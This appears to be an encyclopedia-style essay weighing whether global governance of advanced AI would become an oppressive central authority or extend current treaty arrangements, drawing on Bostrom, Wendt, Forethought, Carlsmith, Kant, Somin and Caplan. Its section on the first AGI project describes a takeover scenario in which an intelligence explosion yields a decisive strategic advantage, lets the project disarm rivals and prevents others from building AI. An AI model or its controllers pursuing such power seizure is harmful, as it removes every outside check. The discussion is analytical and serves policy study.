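# Whether global governance of advanced AI would become oppressive or extend current arrangements

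## The two outcomes and how to tell them apart

Global governance of advanced AI is the set of rules and bodies through which countries handle the problems AI creates between them. Advanced AI means systems at least as capable as the best of 2026, up to those that outperform people at nearly all intellectual work. Writers on the subject often contrast two futures. In one, a single authority controls these systems worldwide, and many people fear it would become a tyranny. In the other, states and firms continue to handle AI much as they handle aviation or medicines, through national laws, treaties, technical standards and market competition.

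Few technologies prompt serious talk of a world authority. Nuclear weapons did, and in *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), a political scientist and the head of an AI company, explained why AI does too. Outside China, they wrote, a handful of specialist companies decide what the most capable systems can do and who may use them, and most countries have neither the money nor the know-how to compete. Training such systems takes a great deal of compute (processing power in specialised chips), so a regulator would have only a few places to watch. But harm could occur anywhere, because people can copy a finished system across borders at almost no cost. Bremmer and Suleyman concluded that AI governance "can have no gaps". They also expected governments to use AI to watch and control their own populations. A world authority could presumably do the same, with better means of enforcement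 than any ruler has had. Yet Bremmer and Suleyman proposed bodies modelled on the Financial Stability Board and the International Monetary Fund, which governments join by choice, and it is hard to see how such bodies would leave no gaps.

### Terms

*Our Global Neighborhood*, a 1995 report by a panel of public figures called the Commission on Global Governance, did much to popularise the phrase "global governance". It defined governance as "the many ways individuals and institutions, public and private, manage their common affairs", counted corporations and citizens' movements among the participants, and added that none of this implied a world government. Koenig-Archibugi (2019), in *Global governance*, draws a sharper distinction between governance, which is the making and running of rules that help people and organisations to cooperate, and a government, which is an organisation that administers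 and enforces such rules. Governance can exist without a government. For example, countries deal jointly with the thinning of the ozone layer, although no authority above them gives them orders.

A central global authority, by contrast, could make binding decisions about AI for the whole world and enforce them against any state or firm. No body holds such power over any technology today, so the examples are proposals. In 1946, after the atomic bombings of Japan, Albert Einstein called for a body that would settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision and have "the sole disposition of offensive weapons", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) recounts. Einstein called this a world government, but the powers he listed covered only war and weapons, while a world government in the full sense has general powers of government. Dante's plan from the early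 fourteenth century fits that sense better. He proposed a single monarch over all the kings of the earth, who would keep the peace because he already possessed everything and wanted nothing more. In modern times, the international lawyer Richard Falk listed four minimum requirements for a world government: compulsory settlement of disputes by a third party under law, complete disarmament of states, a world legislature with means of enforcement, and some centralised leadership.

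The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "singleton" is more abstract. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could qualify. So could a moral code, if enough people followed it and favoured others who did that people no longer gained by rejecting it. A central authority over AI alone need not be a singleton, since it might not control taxes or borders. But if advanced AI became the main source of military and economic power, whoever could stop everyone else from building it would already have most of the power needed to prevent threats to their supremacy. An authority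 over AI may therefore be closer to becoming a singleton than an authority over, say, aviation would be.

Continuation is the outcome in which nation-states, firms and markets keep governing AI, linked by treaties and standards that they can refuse or leave. The Universal Postal Union, which sets the rules for mail between countries, is an example of such an arrangement. On 17 October 2018 the United States gave a year's notice that it would leave the Union, because it thought the rates that postal services paid one another for delivering small packets from abroad unfairly favoured China and some other countries. In September 2019 the members met in Geneva and agreed to raise the rates faster and to phase in rates that countries set for themselves. The United States stayed, as the Union reported in *US officially revokes intent to withdraw from postal union* (2019). Nobody could have forced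 it to remain, and the other members changed the rules to keep it.

### Five measures

Many arrangements are possible between Dante's monarch and a postal treaty, so it is better to treat the two outcomes as the ends of a range. An arrangement's position on that range depends on five measures.

- Scope is how much the arrangement covers, from a single activity, such as training very large AI systems, to everything that governments do.
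- Decision is who decides and by what vote. A rule of unanimity leaves every state a veto, and a majority vote or a small council does not.
- Compulsion is what happens to a party that disobeys, which may be nothing, the loss of some benefit, or an armed attack. It depends on verification, the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others keep it, because nobody can punish a breach that nobody has found.
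- Exit is whether a state can leave and, separately, whether a person can.
- Expiry is whether the arrangement ends on a set date unless its members renew it, or runs on until somebody gathers the votes to stop it.

A ratchet occurs when governments take powers in an emergency and afterwards give only some of them back. Lock-in is a state of affairs that, once established, would last for a very long time because nothing within it can change it. Bostrom thought that a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge before it grew.

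Three familiar bodies show how the measures work: the Universal Postal Union, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the United Nations Security Council. Their founding texts are the Union's constitution as amended up to 2021, the IAEA's statute and the UN Charter.

| Measure | Universal Postal Union | IAEA | UN Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Mail between countries | Peaceful uses of atomic energy, with checks against military use where states request or agree to them | International peace and security; the Council itself determines what counts as a threat |
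| Decision | A congress of all members | A Board of Governors, mostly by simple majority, with places for the members most advanced in atomic technology | Nine votes of fifteen, including those of the five permanent members |
| Compulsion | Rules bind members; disputes go to arbitration | Inspection; loss of assistance and materials; suspension; a report to the Security Council | Economic sanctions, blockade and armed force |
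| Exit | One year after notice | By written notice | No withdrawal clause |
| Expiry | Open-ended, since 1874 | Open-ended, since the 1950s | Open-ended, since 1945 |

The postal union sits close to continuation on most rows, although its main rules do bind every member. The IAEA is harder to place. Its inspectors have a right of access "at all times to all places and data" that they need for their checks, which sounds like the power of a strong central body. Under the statute, though, that right applies only to the Agency's own projects and to arrangements where states have asked for safeguards, and the Agency can do little to a determined violator beyond cutting off help and reporting the case to New York. (Other treaties add to these duties, and the Agency's record in practice is a separate matter from its statute.)

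Of the three, the Security Council comes nearest to a central authority. All members of the United Nations agree to carry out its decisions. The Charter bars the organisation from intervening in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except when the Council takes enforcement measures. Leaving might not help a state much either, since the Charter requires the United Nations to ensure that even non-members follow its principles as far as peace and security require. The Council is limited by its voting rule. A party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on sanctions or force, so each permanent member can block action against itself. This matters for AI because the United States and China, the two countries that Bremmer and Suleyman thought mattered most, both hold permanent seats. If governments added AI to the Council's work, the Council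 could act as a central authority over most of the world, but the five permanent members would be in roughly the same position as under continuation.

The measures do not add up to a single score, and an arrangement can rank high on one and low on another. A person worried about tyranny should probably care more about exit and expiry than about scope. An AI-only body that nobody can leave or end, and that may inspect every computer, could do more damage to liberty than a sprawling organisation that members are free to ignore. The ability to leave is also worth more to large countries than to small ones. The American threat to leave the postal union swayed the other members partly because so much mail was at stake, and a small country's threat is unlikely to have led to a special congress. All the exits in the table are for governments, so an individual who wanted to leave would have to emigrate,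 which requires having somewhere else to go.

### Four questions

People in this debate tend to conflate four questions. How likely is a central authority over advanced AI? If one is created, how likely is it to be oppressive? How likely are current arrangements to continue? If they do, how likely are they to lead to catastrophe or their own form of oppression?

Older arguments about world government also mix these questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the objections into those about feasibility, desirability and necessity, which correspond roughly to the first, second and fourth questions. Falk answered two at once when he called humane governance without a world government both the more likely and the more desirable course. Koenig-Archibugi disputes both judgments in *The controversial case for a world government*, arguing that a world government may be more plausible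 than people suppose and need not bring tyranny. Either writer could be right about feasibility and wrong about desirability, or the reverse.

An invented example shows why the separation matters. Suppose someone gives a central authority a 10 per cent chance, a continuation of current arrangements 80 per cent, and other outcomes, such as a collapse of organised government or a machine that nobody controls, the remaining 10 per cent. She thinks a central authority would turn oppressive half the time, and that continuation would lead to oppression on a comparable scale one time in five. The chance of oppression is then 0.10 × 0.50, or 5 per cent, through a central authority and 0.80 × 0.20, or 16 per cent, through continuation. She should expect most of the danger to come from continuation, even though she considers it safer, because it is more likely to happen. If a government asked her which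 of the two to build, she should still advise against the central authority.

An outcome can be both oppressive and an extension of current arrangements. An authority is oppressive if it takes away basic liberties and the people under it cannot remove, resist or escape it. Some national governments fit that description now. The extreme case is totalitarianism, in which one party or leader tries to control all of social life through surveillance and terror. The regimes that gave the word its meaning each governed one state among many. Falk went further and called the whole contemporary world order "inhumane governance", pointing to severe poverty, the denial of rights to vulnerable groups and the continuing use of war as a tool of policy. His complaint is broader than oppression in the strict sense, but it counts against treating the present order as a harmless default. Bremmer and Suleyman's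 forecast that AI would make the tools of repression more effective was also about existing governments.

Central authority is not oppressive by definition. Bostrom allowed for a singleton whose goals are decided by its inhabitants or their elected representatives, and for one that enforces a few background conditions and is otherwise almost undetectable in daily life. The second question is whether anyone could build such a singleton and keep it that way. The two outcomes could also overlap, since states could extend current arrangements treaty by treaty until they had created a central authority without intending to.

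### Three roles of catastrophe

A catastrophe is an event that kills or ruins people on a very large scale, while an incident is only a warning of one. Catastrophe plays three roles in the argument, and people often mistake claims about one for claims about another.

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton of a good type was that it could avert disasters that separate states may be unable to avert, such as an arms race that ends in extinction. To prevent such harm through governance, people would have to act before it happens, based on a danger they have not seen.

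Catastrophes also change governance. Bostrom observed that the two most ambitious attempts at limited world government, the League of Nations and the United Nations, both grew out of world wars. The first war killed almost ten million people and the second more than fifty million, but neither led to a world government. After the second, the victors created a council with real power to compel states and kept a veto over it for themselves. Two cases are very little evidence, but they don't support the idea that a large enough disaster creates a central authority by itself.

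Finally, governance could collapse altogether. The Commission on Global Governance pointed to Liberia and Somalia in the early 1990s, where violence had destroyed public order and civil institutions. A similar collapse worldwide would leave neither a central authority nor a continuation of current arrangements. Anyone who predicts that an AI disaster would bring about a world authority is therefore assuming that the disaster would be severe enough to break political habits but mild enough to leave governments able to build something new.

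### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has observed a central authority over a technology, or a world with AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, so all the evidence on the four questions is indirect. *Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's literature, lists theory, abstract models, wargames, historical cases, expert surveys, forecasts and political philosophy among the sources researchers use. Researchers can use theory to describe how a central authority might arise or go bad, but they can learn very little from it about how often either would happen. The texts of proposed institutions show what powers their designers would grant, but the people who later hold those powers may use them differently. There have been only a few real attempts to control dangerous technologies, and most involved physical materials that are harder to copy than software. Statistical studies of emergencies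 cover many more cases, but only of national governments, so applying their findings to the whole world requires a further argument.

The most direct evidence is what governments have done about AI up to the end of 2026, but that record is short. It comes from a period in which AI had caused incidents but no catastrophe, so it cannot show how governments would behave after one. Surveys and forecasts address the future, but they collect opinions about events with no close precedent, and nobody can yet check who was right on most of the questions that matter. Wargames have people make decisions under pressure, although the players know the consequences are not real.

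## Theoretical arguments that a single global authority would arise

Writers have given four main reasons to expect a single global authority or to think that the world needs one. Two are predictions. Political units have grown for thousands of years and may keep growing until only one remains, or the first project to build human-level AI may end up governing everyone. The other two are about safety. Some future invention might be so destructive that only worldwide policing could prevent disaster, and a halt on AI development might last for decades only if a world government enforced it. Someone can accept either safety argument and still doubt that such an authority will ever exist, since governments often fail to do what safety requires.

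### The growth of political units

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thought this more likely true than not, but gave no date. His main evidence was a historical trend towards larger units. People lived first in hunter-gatherer bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently they have added regional alliances and international organisations. If the trend continues, it ends in a single unit. He thought developments such as better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI could push it along, while the spread of encryption could hold it back.

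The number of states rose during the twentieth century, which seems to count against the trend Bostrom describes. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, mainly because the European empires and later the Soviet Union broke up. A defender of the trend can answer that Bostrom was tracking the highest level at which people organise, and that nearly all the new states joined the United Nations. That answer is only partly right, because the United Nations doesn't tax or police people as empires did, so the top level of organisation became much weaker as it became wider.

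There is also no reason to expect a trend to continue without a mechanism. Alexander Wendt, then at the University of Chicago, proposed one in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003). *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) called him perhaps the most influential American theorist of international relations. Wendt defined a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence.

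Wendt's mechanism works on two levels. At the lower level, individuals and groups struggle to have others recognise their standing. At the upper level, states live in what theorists call anarchy, with no authority above them. Because no state can be sure of the others, each one arms, and the competition makes military technology more and more destructive. War eventually does more damage than any state can bear, while the same technological changes make it possible to organise a state on a larger scale. Hegel had thought that the struggle for recognition binds individuals into a common state but leaves the states themselves self-sufficient. Wendt replied that modern weapons destroy this self-sufficiency, so the struggle between states should also lead to a shared identity and then a common state.

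He divided the process into five stages, each a response to the instability of the one before. *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (Shannon, 2005), a critique of the theory, describes the first as a "Hobbesian" system of states, in which each must fear the rest, and the second as a "Lockean" society of states, which accept one another's right to exist. The third is a world society, the fourth is a system of collective security in which all states defend each other, and the fifth is the world state.

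Wendt's explanation is teleological, meaning that it explains a process by the end towards which it moves. He compared the process to the growth of an embryo. A puppy does not try to become a dog, but it will become one unless disease or death interrupts. The comparison supports his argument less than it seems to, because biologists know how puppies develop from observing many of them, whereas there has only been one international system and nobody has seen its full development. The exception for death also matters because the process is driven by increasingly destructive war, which might end civilisation before it produced a common government.

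Critics concentrated on Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. Shannon argued that Wendt's theory neglects human choice and yet relies on it, and that talk of inevitability drew attention away from the conditions under which people might build a world state. An essay published by E-International Relations raised the problem of path dependence, in which small and almost random interventions can set institutions on a course that later generations find hard to leave. If institutions develop this way, history need not lead to one outcome.

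Wendt anticipated some of this. He allowed that human agency matters on every path and that progress may stall for long periods, and claimed only that every path ends in a world state. But that makes the theory very hard to test, because a century in which new states form can count as a stall. In 2003 he guessed that a world state would emerge in 100 to 200 years, between about 2103 and 2203, though he added that his argument didn't depend on the guess. A world state that emerged then would come too late to decide who may build advanced AI in this century. His chosen model is also voluntary. According to Selke's student newspaper report on one of his talks, Wendt pointed to the European Union as an example for the future and said that superpowers would find the theory hardest to accept because they have the most to lose. Britain has since left the Union, and the superpowers he had in mind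 are the states that matter most for AI.

### The first project to build human-level AI

A global authority could arise much faster from a single AI project. *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) argues that if one company, country or group of countries were the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), the project might become a world government in practice, even if nobody had set out to create one. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

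The argument assumes that developers can make an AI system reliably follow instructions, in which case someone must decide whose instructions it follows. Forethought expected the project's governing board to do this by default. The board would settle unclear cases and could rewrite the system's rules, which would give it control of the AGI and any systems the AGI built. If AI systems then took over the work of improving AI, progress might accelerate in an "intelligence explosion" until it produced systems far more capable than people. The project would by then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. It might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a comparable system. It could choose to give power back,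 for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

Such an authority would differ from any that states have negotiated. A small board would make the decisions, and because there would be no treaty or member states, no state could withdraw or let the arrangement lapse.

How likely a single global authority is to arise depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion. A six-month lead matters little if the important advances take ten years, but it is decisive if they take a few weeks. Scale is how long rapid progress can continue before it hits some limit, and therefore how powerful the final systems are. Concentration is the extent to which the leading project can manage without outsiders. If it has to keep buying chips from foreign firms, those firms and their governments can demand a share of control.

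Forethought considered a private company the least likely kind of AI project to end up in charge of the world. A company's home government starts with far more military and police power. It can monitor the company and, once the danger becomes clear, take it over or threaten to. A government project has no such superior, though other countries could still threaten war or withhold parts for making semiconductors unless they received copies of the model. A multilateral project, run by a consortium of governments, would be the hardest to stop because it would have more force of its own, could include the whole semiconductor supply chain and would leave fewer hostile states outside. On this argument, a multilateral project has the best chance of becoming a world government, even though it may look the mildest of the three.

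The weak point is the period before the lead becomes decisive. Other governments would have strong reasons to act during it, and Forethought itself expected that some might steal the model, cut corners on safety in order to catch up, or attack. The outcome then depends on a race between the project's growth and everyone else's reaction. Forethought's answer was that, given how little anyone knows, nobody can rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. This is reasonable as a ground for preparation, but it is a low bar for a forecast, and the three conditions have to hold together. (Economists and others have offered reasons to expect slower or more dispersed progress, which are part of the case for continuation.)

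Forethought also asked how a project should be set up in case it did become a government. It preferred a government-led project to a private one, because company boards are not designed to hold political power and a chief executive could outwit or ignore them. It wanted several governments involved, all of them democracies. It would not include every country, because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power and a world electorate might be less attached to democracy. It cited a survey of citizens of 24 countries in which 64 per cent approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a project.

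Countries would hold fixed, weighted votes, because if votes followed population, a country could gain power by increasing its population. Forethought believed that digital citizens might make this easy. The arrangement would be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as happened with the international satellite organisation Intelsat. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty.

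A simple calculation in the note supports the preference for several governments. Suppose each democratic leader has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. With one leader in charge, the risk is 20 per cent. If four leaders would have to act together, it falls to 0.16 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The calculation assumes that the four leaders' intentions are independent, which is doubtful, because a crisis or a sudden chance of unlimited power would tempt all of them at once. It also assumes that no single government could seize the computers on its own territory and shut the others out.

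Forethought called the note's recommendations weakly held and the note itself closer to work in progress than its usual publications. It claimed only that the possibility of a world government makes these features more desirable. Other considerations might outweigh that. For example, a government-led project might concentrate power more than a private one, because governments face fewer checks than companies do.

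### Inventions that civilisation could not survive

The argument from dangerous inventions goes back to Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom compared technological progress to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an invention and its colour shows how beneficial or dangerous it is. White balls greatly improve human welfare, while a black ball is a technology that "by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has invented such a technology so far, but people keep inventing things and have no way to uninvent them. Much of the later debate responds to the paper's wording, which Tabarrok quotes at length in a critical reply, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*.

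Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he called the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he meant an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts for over a decade. In an early response, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) summarised the default condition as a dangerous combination of limited capacity for preventive policing, inadequate global governance, and people with such varied motives that some of them would use a destructive technology if they could.

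The danger can come from individuals or from states. Bostrom's "type-1 vulnerability" arises when a technology is so destructive and so easy to obtain that someone is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe with it. His example was "easy nukes", an imagined world in which physicists had discovered a simple way to set off a nuclear explosion. Investigating such an attack afterwards would help little, so governments would have to prevent it. Rivalry between states creates other vulnerabilities, because a state may gain from building or using a weapon even when all states would be better off without it. Domestic police cannot restrain their own government, but an effective global authority could forbid every state from using the weapon destructively.

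The two remedies are therefore preventive policing and global governance. Against a type-1 danger, the world would need both, because the catastrophe could start in any single country with poor policing. To show how far the policing might have to go, Bostrom described a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck and would not be allowed to take it off. Its cameras and microphones would send encrypted recordings to computers, where AI systems would interpret them in real time. If the software flagged something suspicious, an officer would look at the recording and could speak to the wearer or send a police unit.

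Bostrom said that the hypothesis gave a "pro tanto" reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He added that the reason's strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and he also discussed the drawbacks of surveillance. Critics have often treated his argument as a plan that he wanted governments to carry out. Readers of Tabarrok's essay objected that it presented an analysis as a recommendation, and they were largely right, although Bostrom's conditional claims are strong. He wrote that civilisation would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with inventions that let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people, and that in some scenarios it would need this before the invention appeared.

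Hanson was sceptical that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable in this way, and he worried about relying too heavily on governance to deal with extreme scenarios. More governance has drawbacks even if the extreme danger never arrives, so he wanted people to weigh those drawbacks against the protection it offers.

Tabarrok made a more detailed case, arguing first that one invention can counteract another. Strict surveillance of laboratories is one defence against an engineered disease, but cheap vaccines, better protective equipment or stronger immune systems would also help. If every disastrous invention has an antidote that can also be discovered, it may be safer to make many discoveries at a time, because the antidote is then more likely to arrive before the danger or along with it. If disaster comes some time after discovery, faster progress also shortens the time people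 are exposed.

One of Tabarrok's commenters pointed out that an antidote protects nobody until people have made and distributed it. The defence may also have to work everywhere and all the time, while a weapon may need to work only once and in one place. A catastrophe could therefore follow even if a laboratory discovered the disease and the vaccine on the same afternoon. And if a black ball is a technology that devastates civilisation by default, an invention that ordinary vaccines would defeat does not count as one. Tabarrok's argument is better read as a reason to think that black balls are rare than as a defence against one.

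Centuries of safe inventions are compatible with a dangerous future, as Tabarrok's own figures can be used to show. He estimated that people have made between 220 million and a billion inventions and discoveries without drawing a black ball. The higher figure is equal to 10,000 groups of 100,000. For a clean record to be more likely than not, each group must have had at least a 99.993 per cent chance of being safe, since 0.99993 multiplied by itself 10,000 times is about one half. If the rate of invention keeps growing, people might make 3 billion inventions a year two centuries from now, or 30,000 groups. At the same risk per group, the chance of getting through one such year would be about 12 per cent. The calculation doesn't show that a black ball exists, and the true chance that a group is safe could be higher than 99.993 per cent.

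Tabarrok also argued that a global authority able to prevent catastrophe might not do so. Existing states can already solve many problems inside their borders, yet most of them subsidise fossil fuels and few have a national carbon tax. Organised groups gain from bad policies, while each voter loses little. A world state would spread the losses over billions more people, so those groups could get away with more. (He also thought that a world state would itself be a catastrophic risk, but that is a claim about oppression rather than need.) The argument about incentives is a serious objection to the claim that global governance is sufficient to prevent catastrophe. It is a weaker objection to the claim that governance is necessary, because a power can be necessary even if those who hold it sometimes fail to use it.

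### A halt that lasts

The remaining argument is specific to AI and comes from a 2023 debate among forecasters, activists and people concerned with the long-term future about whether to pause AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* recounted that they could not agree on what a pause meant or whether one was possible, though there was some agreement that governments would have to ban "frontier" models, for example those trained with more compute than GPT-4. Nora Belrose, a participant, argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that the global machinery needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny. She referred readers to Matthew Barnett for the fuller argument about indefinite pauses.

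The argument starts with each country's incentive to break an agreement to hold back advanced AI. Tax havens survive even though most governments would like to close them, because a small country can gain a lot by undercutting the rest. A country that developed advanced AI while the others held back could gain far more. Enforcement would also get harder every year, because better chips and more efficient methods keep reducing the money and equipment needed to train a given system. Inspectors who at first had to watch only a few enormous data centres would later have to watch ordinary computers. To stop the methods from improving, they would also have to police what researchers write and tell one another. No treaty that states are free to leave could sustain this enforcement for decades. Only something like a world government could, and it would probably have to be a police state.

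Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, supplied figures for the middle step in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. He took from earlier research an estimate that the compute required for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would take a little over two years to catch up with a leader that had stopped, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. After ten years, or fifteen halvings, a project would need only about 1/33,000 of the original compute. Carlsmith expected progress to slow during a pause, since fewer people would be working on the problem with fewer machines, although AI systems that do research could speed it up again.

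He drew a more moderate conclusion from these numbers. He thought a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident that for at least a few years nobody would build an AI system capable of ending the world, because a small number of companies make the most advanced chips and the equipment for producing them, and large data centres are hard to hide. He had in mind treaties, inspections and limits on compute that tighten as methods improve, backed by the threat of cyber or military attack if cooperation broke down. None of this requires a body with a monopoly on force. He largely agreed with the pessimists about pauses of several decades. Such a pause might fail because research is hard to restrict, and he found the surveillance needed for high confidence "extremely scary".

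Much then depends on how long a halt would have to last. Carlsmith compared the risk that AI destroys humanity with the other risks people run while they wait. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and he put the yearly risk of some other catastrophe ending civilisation at 0.1 per cent. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thought that safety research could easily achieve this for some years, but perhaps not for decades. Bostrom, counting only the interests of people now alive, argued in 2026 that the best delay would usually be short, perhaps a few years at most once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. If either of them is right, a pause long enough to need a world government would be too long to be worthwhile, though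 that would not reassure someone who expects safety research to take fifty years.

Carlsmith also questioned whether the temptation to defect is as strong as the comparison with tax havens implies. He imagined two rival countries. The chance of extinction is 50 per cent if the first country builds superintelligence alone, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back. If the rival races, the first country does better to race too. If the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk. Suppose the first country values extinction at zero and a world it leads at 100. Racing is then worth 50, and holding back is worth 90 per cent of the value it places on a world the two countries share, so it should hold back if it values that world at more than about 56. Restraint between two governments that saw things this way would be stable without any authority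 above them.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. A government that values the shared world at 40 will race whatever its rival does, and so will one that does not believe in the danger. Carlsmith acknowledged this and pointed to a different pressure towards central authority. A pause is more useful if somebody can eventually declare a new system safe and let work resume. Within a country, a regulator can examine a company's secrets and keep them from its competitors. The United States and China have no neutral examiner, and each would expect the other's officials to pass on what they saw. The countries might pool their research in one project, or one of them might impose the rules on everyone else. So an agreement to hold back could lead to the kind of single project that Forethought described.

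Another reply is that a lasting halt would indeed require a police state, but governments and voters would almost certainly prefer to end the pause. If so, a very long pause would collapse, and the argument gives no reason to expect a world government. Defenders of the argument can respond that temporary measures sometimes become permanent without anyone choosing that result, as when Germany's three-month suspension of older nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a complete phase-out. But a worldwide halt on AI would require control over other countries, which closing power stations did not.

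### From conditions to probabilities

None of these arguments yields a probability without further assumptions, and the result is very sensitive to them. For instance, Forethought's scenario requires that developers can control their systems, that progress is fast, that it continues for long enough, that one project can manage it alone, and that nobody stops the project in time. Someone who treats these conditions as independent and gives each an 80 per cent chance gets about one in three for the whole scenario. At 30 per cent each, the result is about one in 400. Neither estimate is absurd, and theory cannot settle which is closer.

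The conditions are also not independent, because very fast progress would leave other governments less time to react. Multiplying their separate probabilities could therefore make the scenario look less likely than it is. The theory is more useful for identifying which facts would change the estimate. Evidence that a leading project could do without foreign chips should raise it, and evidence that rivals stay only a few months behind should lower it, unless progress becomes so fast that a few months is a decisive lead.

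## Theoretical arguments that a global authority would be oppressive, and the replies

A global authority that arose by any of these routes could be mild or harsh. The main reason to expect harshness is that a world government would have no neighbours. Today people can sometimes flee a bad government, and other countries can outdo it, shame it or defeat it in war. Several arguments start from the loss of these outside limits, while the replies mostly rely on limits inside the authority, such as a division of powers or a narrow remit. Advanced AI could weaken those internal limits, because they have always depended on people. Rulers need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders, and some have refused at critical moments, but a ruler whose AI systems could do the same work would not need their consent.

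### Size, exit and ignorance

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant looked for a way to end war without merging states. He granted in the *First Supplement* that separate states live in a condition of war unless a federation keeps them from fighting. He still thought this better than one power ruling the rest, because laws lose force as a government's territory grows. He argued that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", stifle whatever was good in its subjects and then collapse into anarchy. He thought lasting peace had to come from a balance among states in lively competition.

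A country's size alone is a poor predictor of tyranny. India has more than 1.4 billion people and changes its government through elections, while some of the worst regimes have ruled small countries. The economist Bryan Caplan noted in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) that a quarter of Cambodians died within three years under the Khmer Rouge, the highest death rate of any totalitarian regime.

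AI would weaken Kant's premise further. Laws presumably lost force with distance because rulers relied on faraway people to apply them. AI officials could apply the same rule in every district, so a large government would need less arbitrary force. But they would also make a bad government harder to bring down, so the despotism that Kant expected to collapse might last.

Ilya Somin, a law professor who supports free trade and a strong presumption of open borders, made a different case in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. His main concern was the loss of "foot voting", which means choosing a government by moving to the place it governs. One ballot almost never decides an election, so most voters have little reason to study what their government does. A decision to emigrate does change a person's life, so anyone making it has good reason to learn about the alternatives.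 Under a world government, people could choose their government only by ballot, and voting would work worse than it does now because voters who know little about their own country's policies would have to judge policies for the whole planet.

Somin also argued that governments treat firms and workers better when they have to compete for them. His example was the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) plan for a 15 per cent minimum tax on multinational companies. About 140 governments endorsed it, but he expected many of them never to pass the necessary laws. A world government could simply impose the tax. Supporters of the tax would see that as an advantage, and a higher tax on companies is far from oppressive. Still, the example shows that a central body gains power when no other government can undercut it.

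Somin acknowledged that a world government could also make moving easier by removing national barriers to migration. People could then choose among regions with different schools, taxes and policing. He doubted that this would happen, because many governments restrict movement even within their own territory. But movement under a world government should be compared with the options people actually have now, and the freedom to leave a country is of little use to someone whom no other country will admit.

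AI could make foot voting a weaker check on rulers than Somin assumed, even if the world keeps its separate states. Governments compete for people partly because they need workers. If AI does most of the work, a government loses little when people leave, and other governments gain little by taking them in. Refugees would still be better off if they had another country to flee to.

### No outside force to end it

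In his chapter, Caplan asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century ended and whether a world regime would end in the same ways. Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years because it lost a war. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did, so Caplan thinks a more cautious Hitler would have ruled for life.

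Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and change came from their successors. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin, released most of the slave labourers and let some of Stalin's critics publish, which demoralised the Communist Party. Other leaders later removed him. But as the veterans of Stalin's time grew old, the Party had trouble finding a reliable one to lead it. In 1985 it chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, and his moderate reforms soon got out of control. In China, Deng Xiaoping came to power after Mao's death in 1976, effectively privatised farming and moved towards a market economy. China remained a dictatorship but stopped trying to control every part of life.

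Caplan pointed out that Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He thought the new leaders changed course mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can hide this by closing its borders, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But a closed country learns slowly, and it may fall so far behind that a rival can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian government therefore had to choose between exposing its future leaders to foreign ideas and growing dangerously weak.

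A totalitarian world state would not face that choice, because its future leaders would have no freer country to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Technology might then solve the rest of the succession problem. Caplan thought that better surveillance of the public would add little, since the later Soviet Union kept people in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He thought the real threat to the regime was secret sceptics inside the party. Brain scans or genetic tests might keep them out, drugs might make them docile, and longer lives for leaders would postpone the succession.

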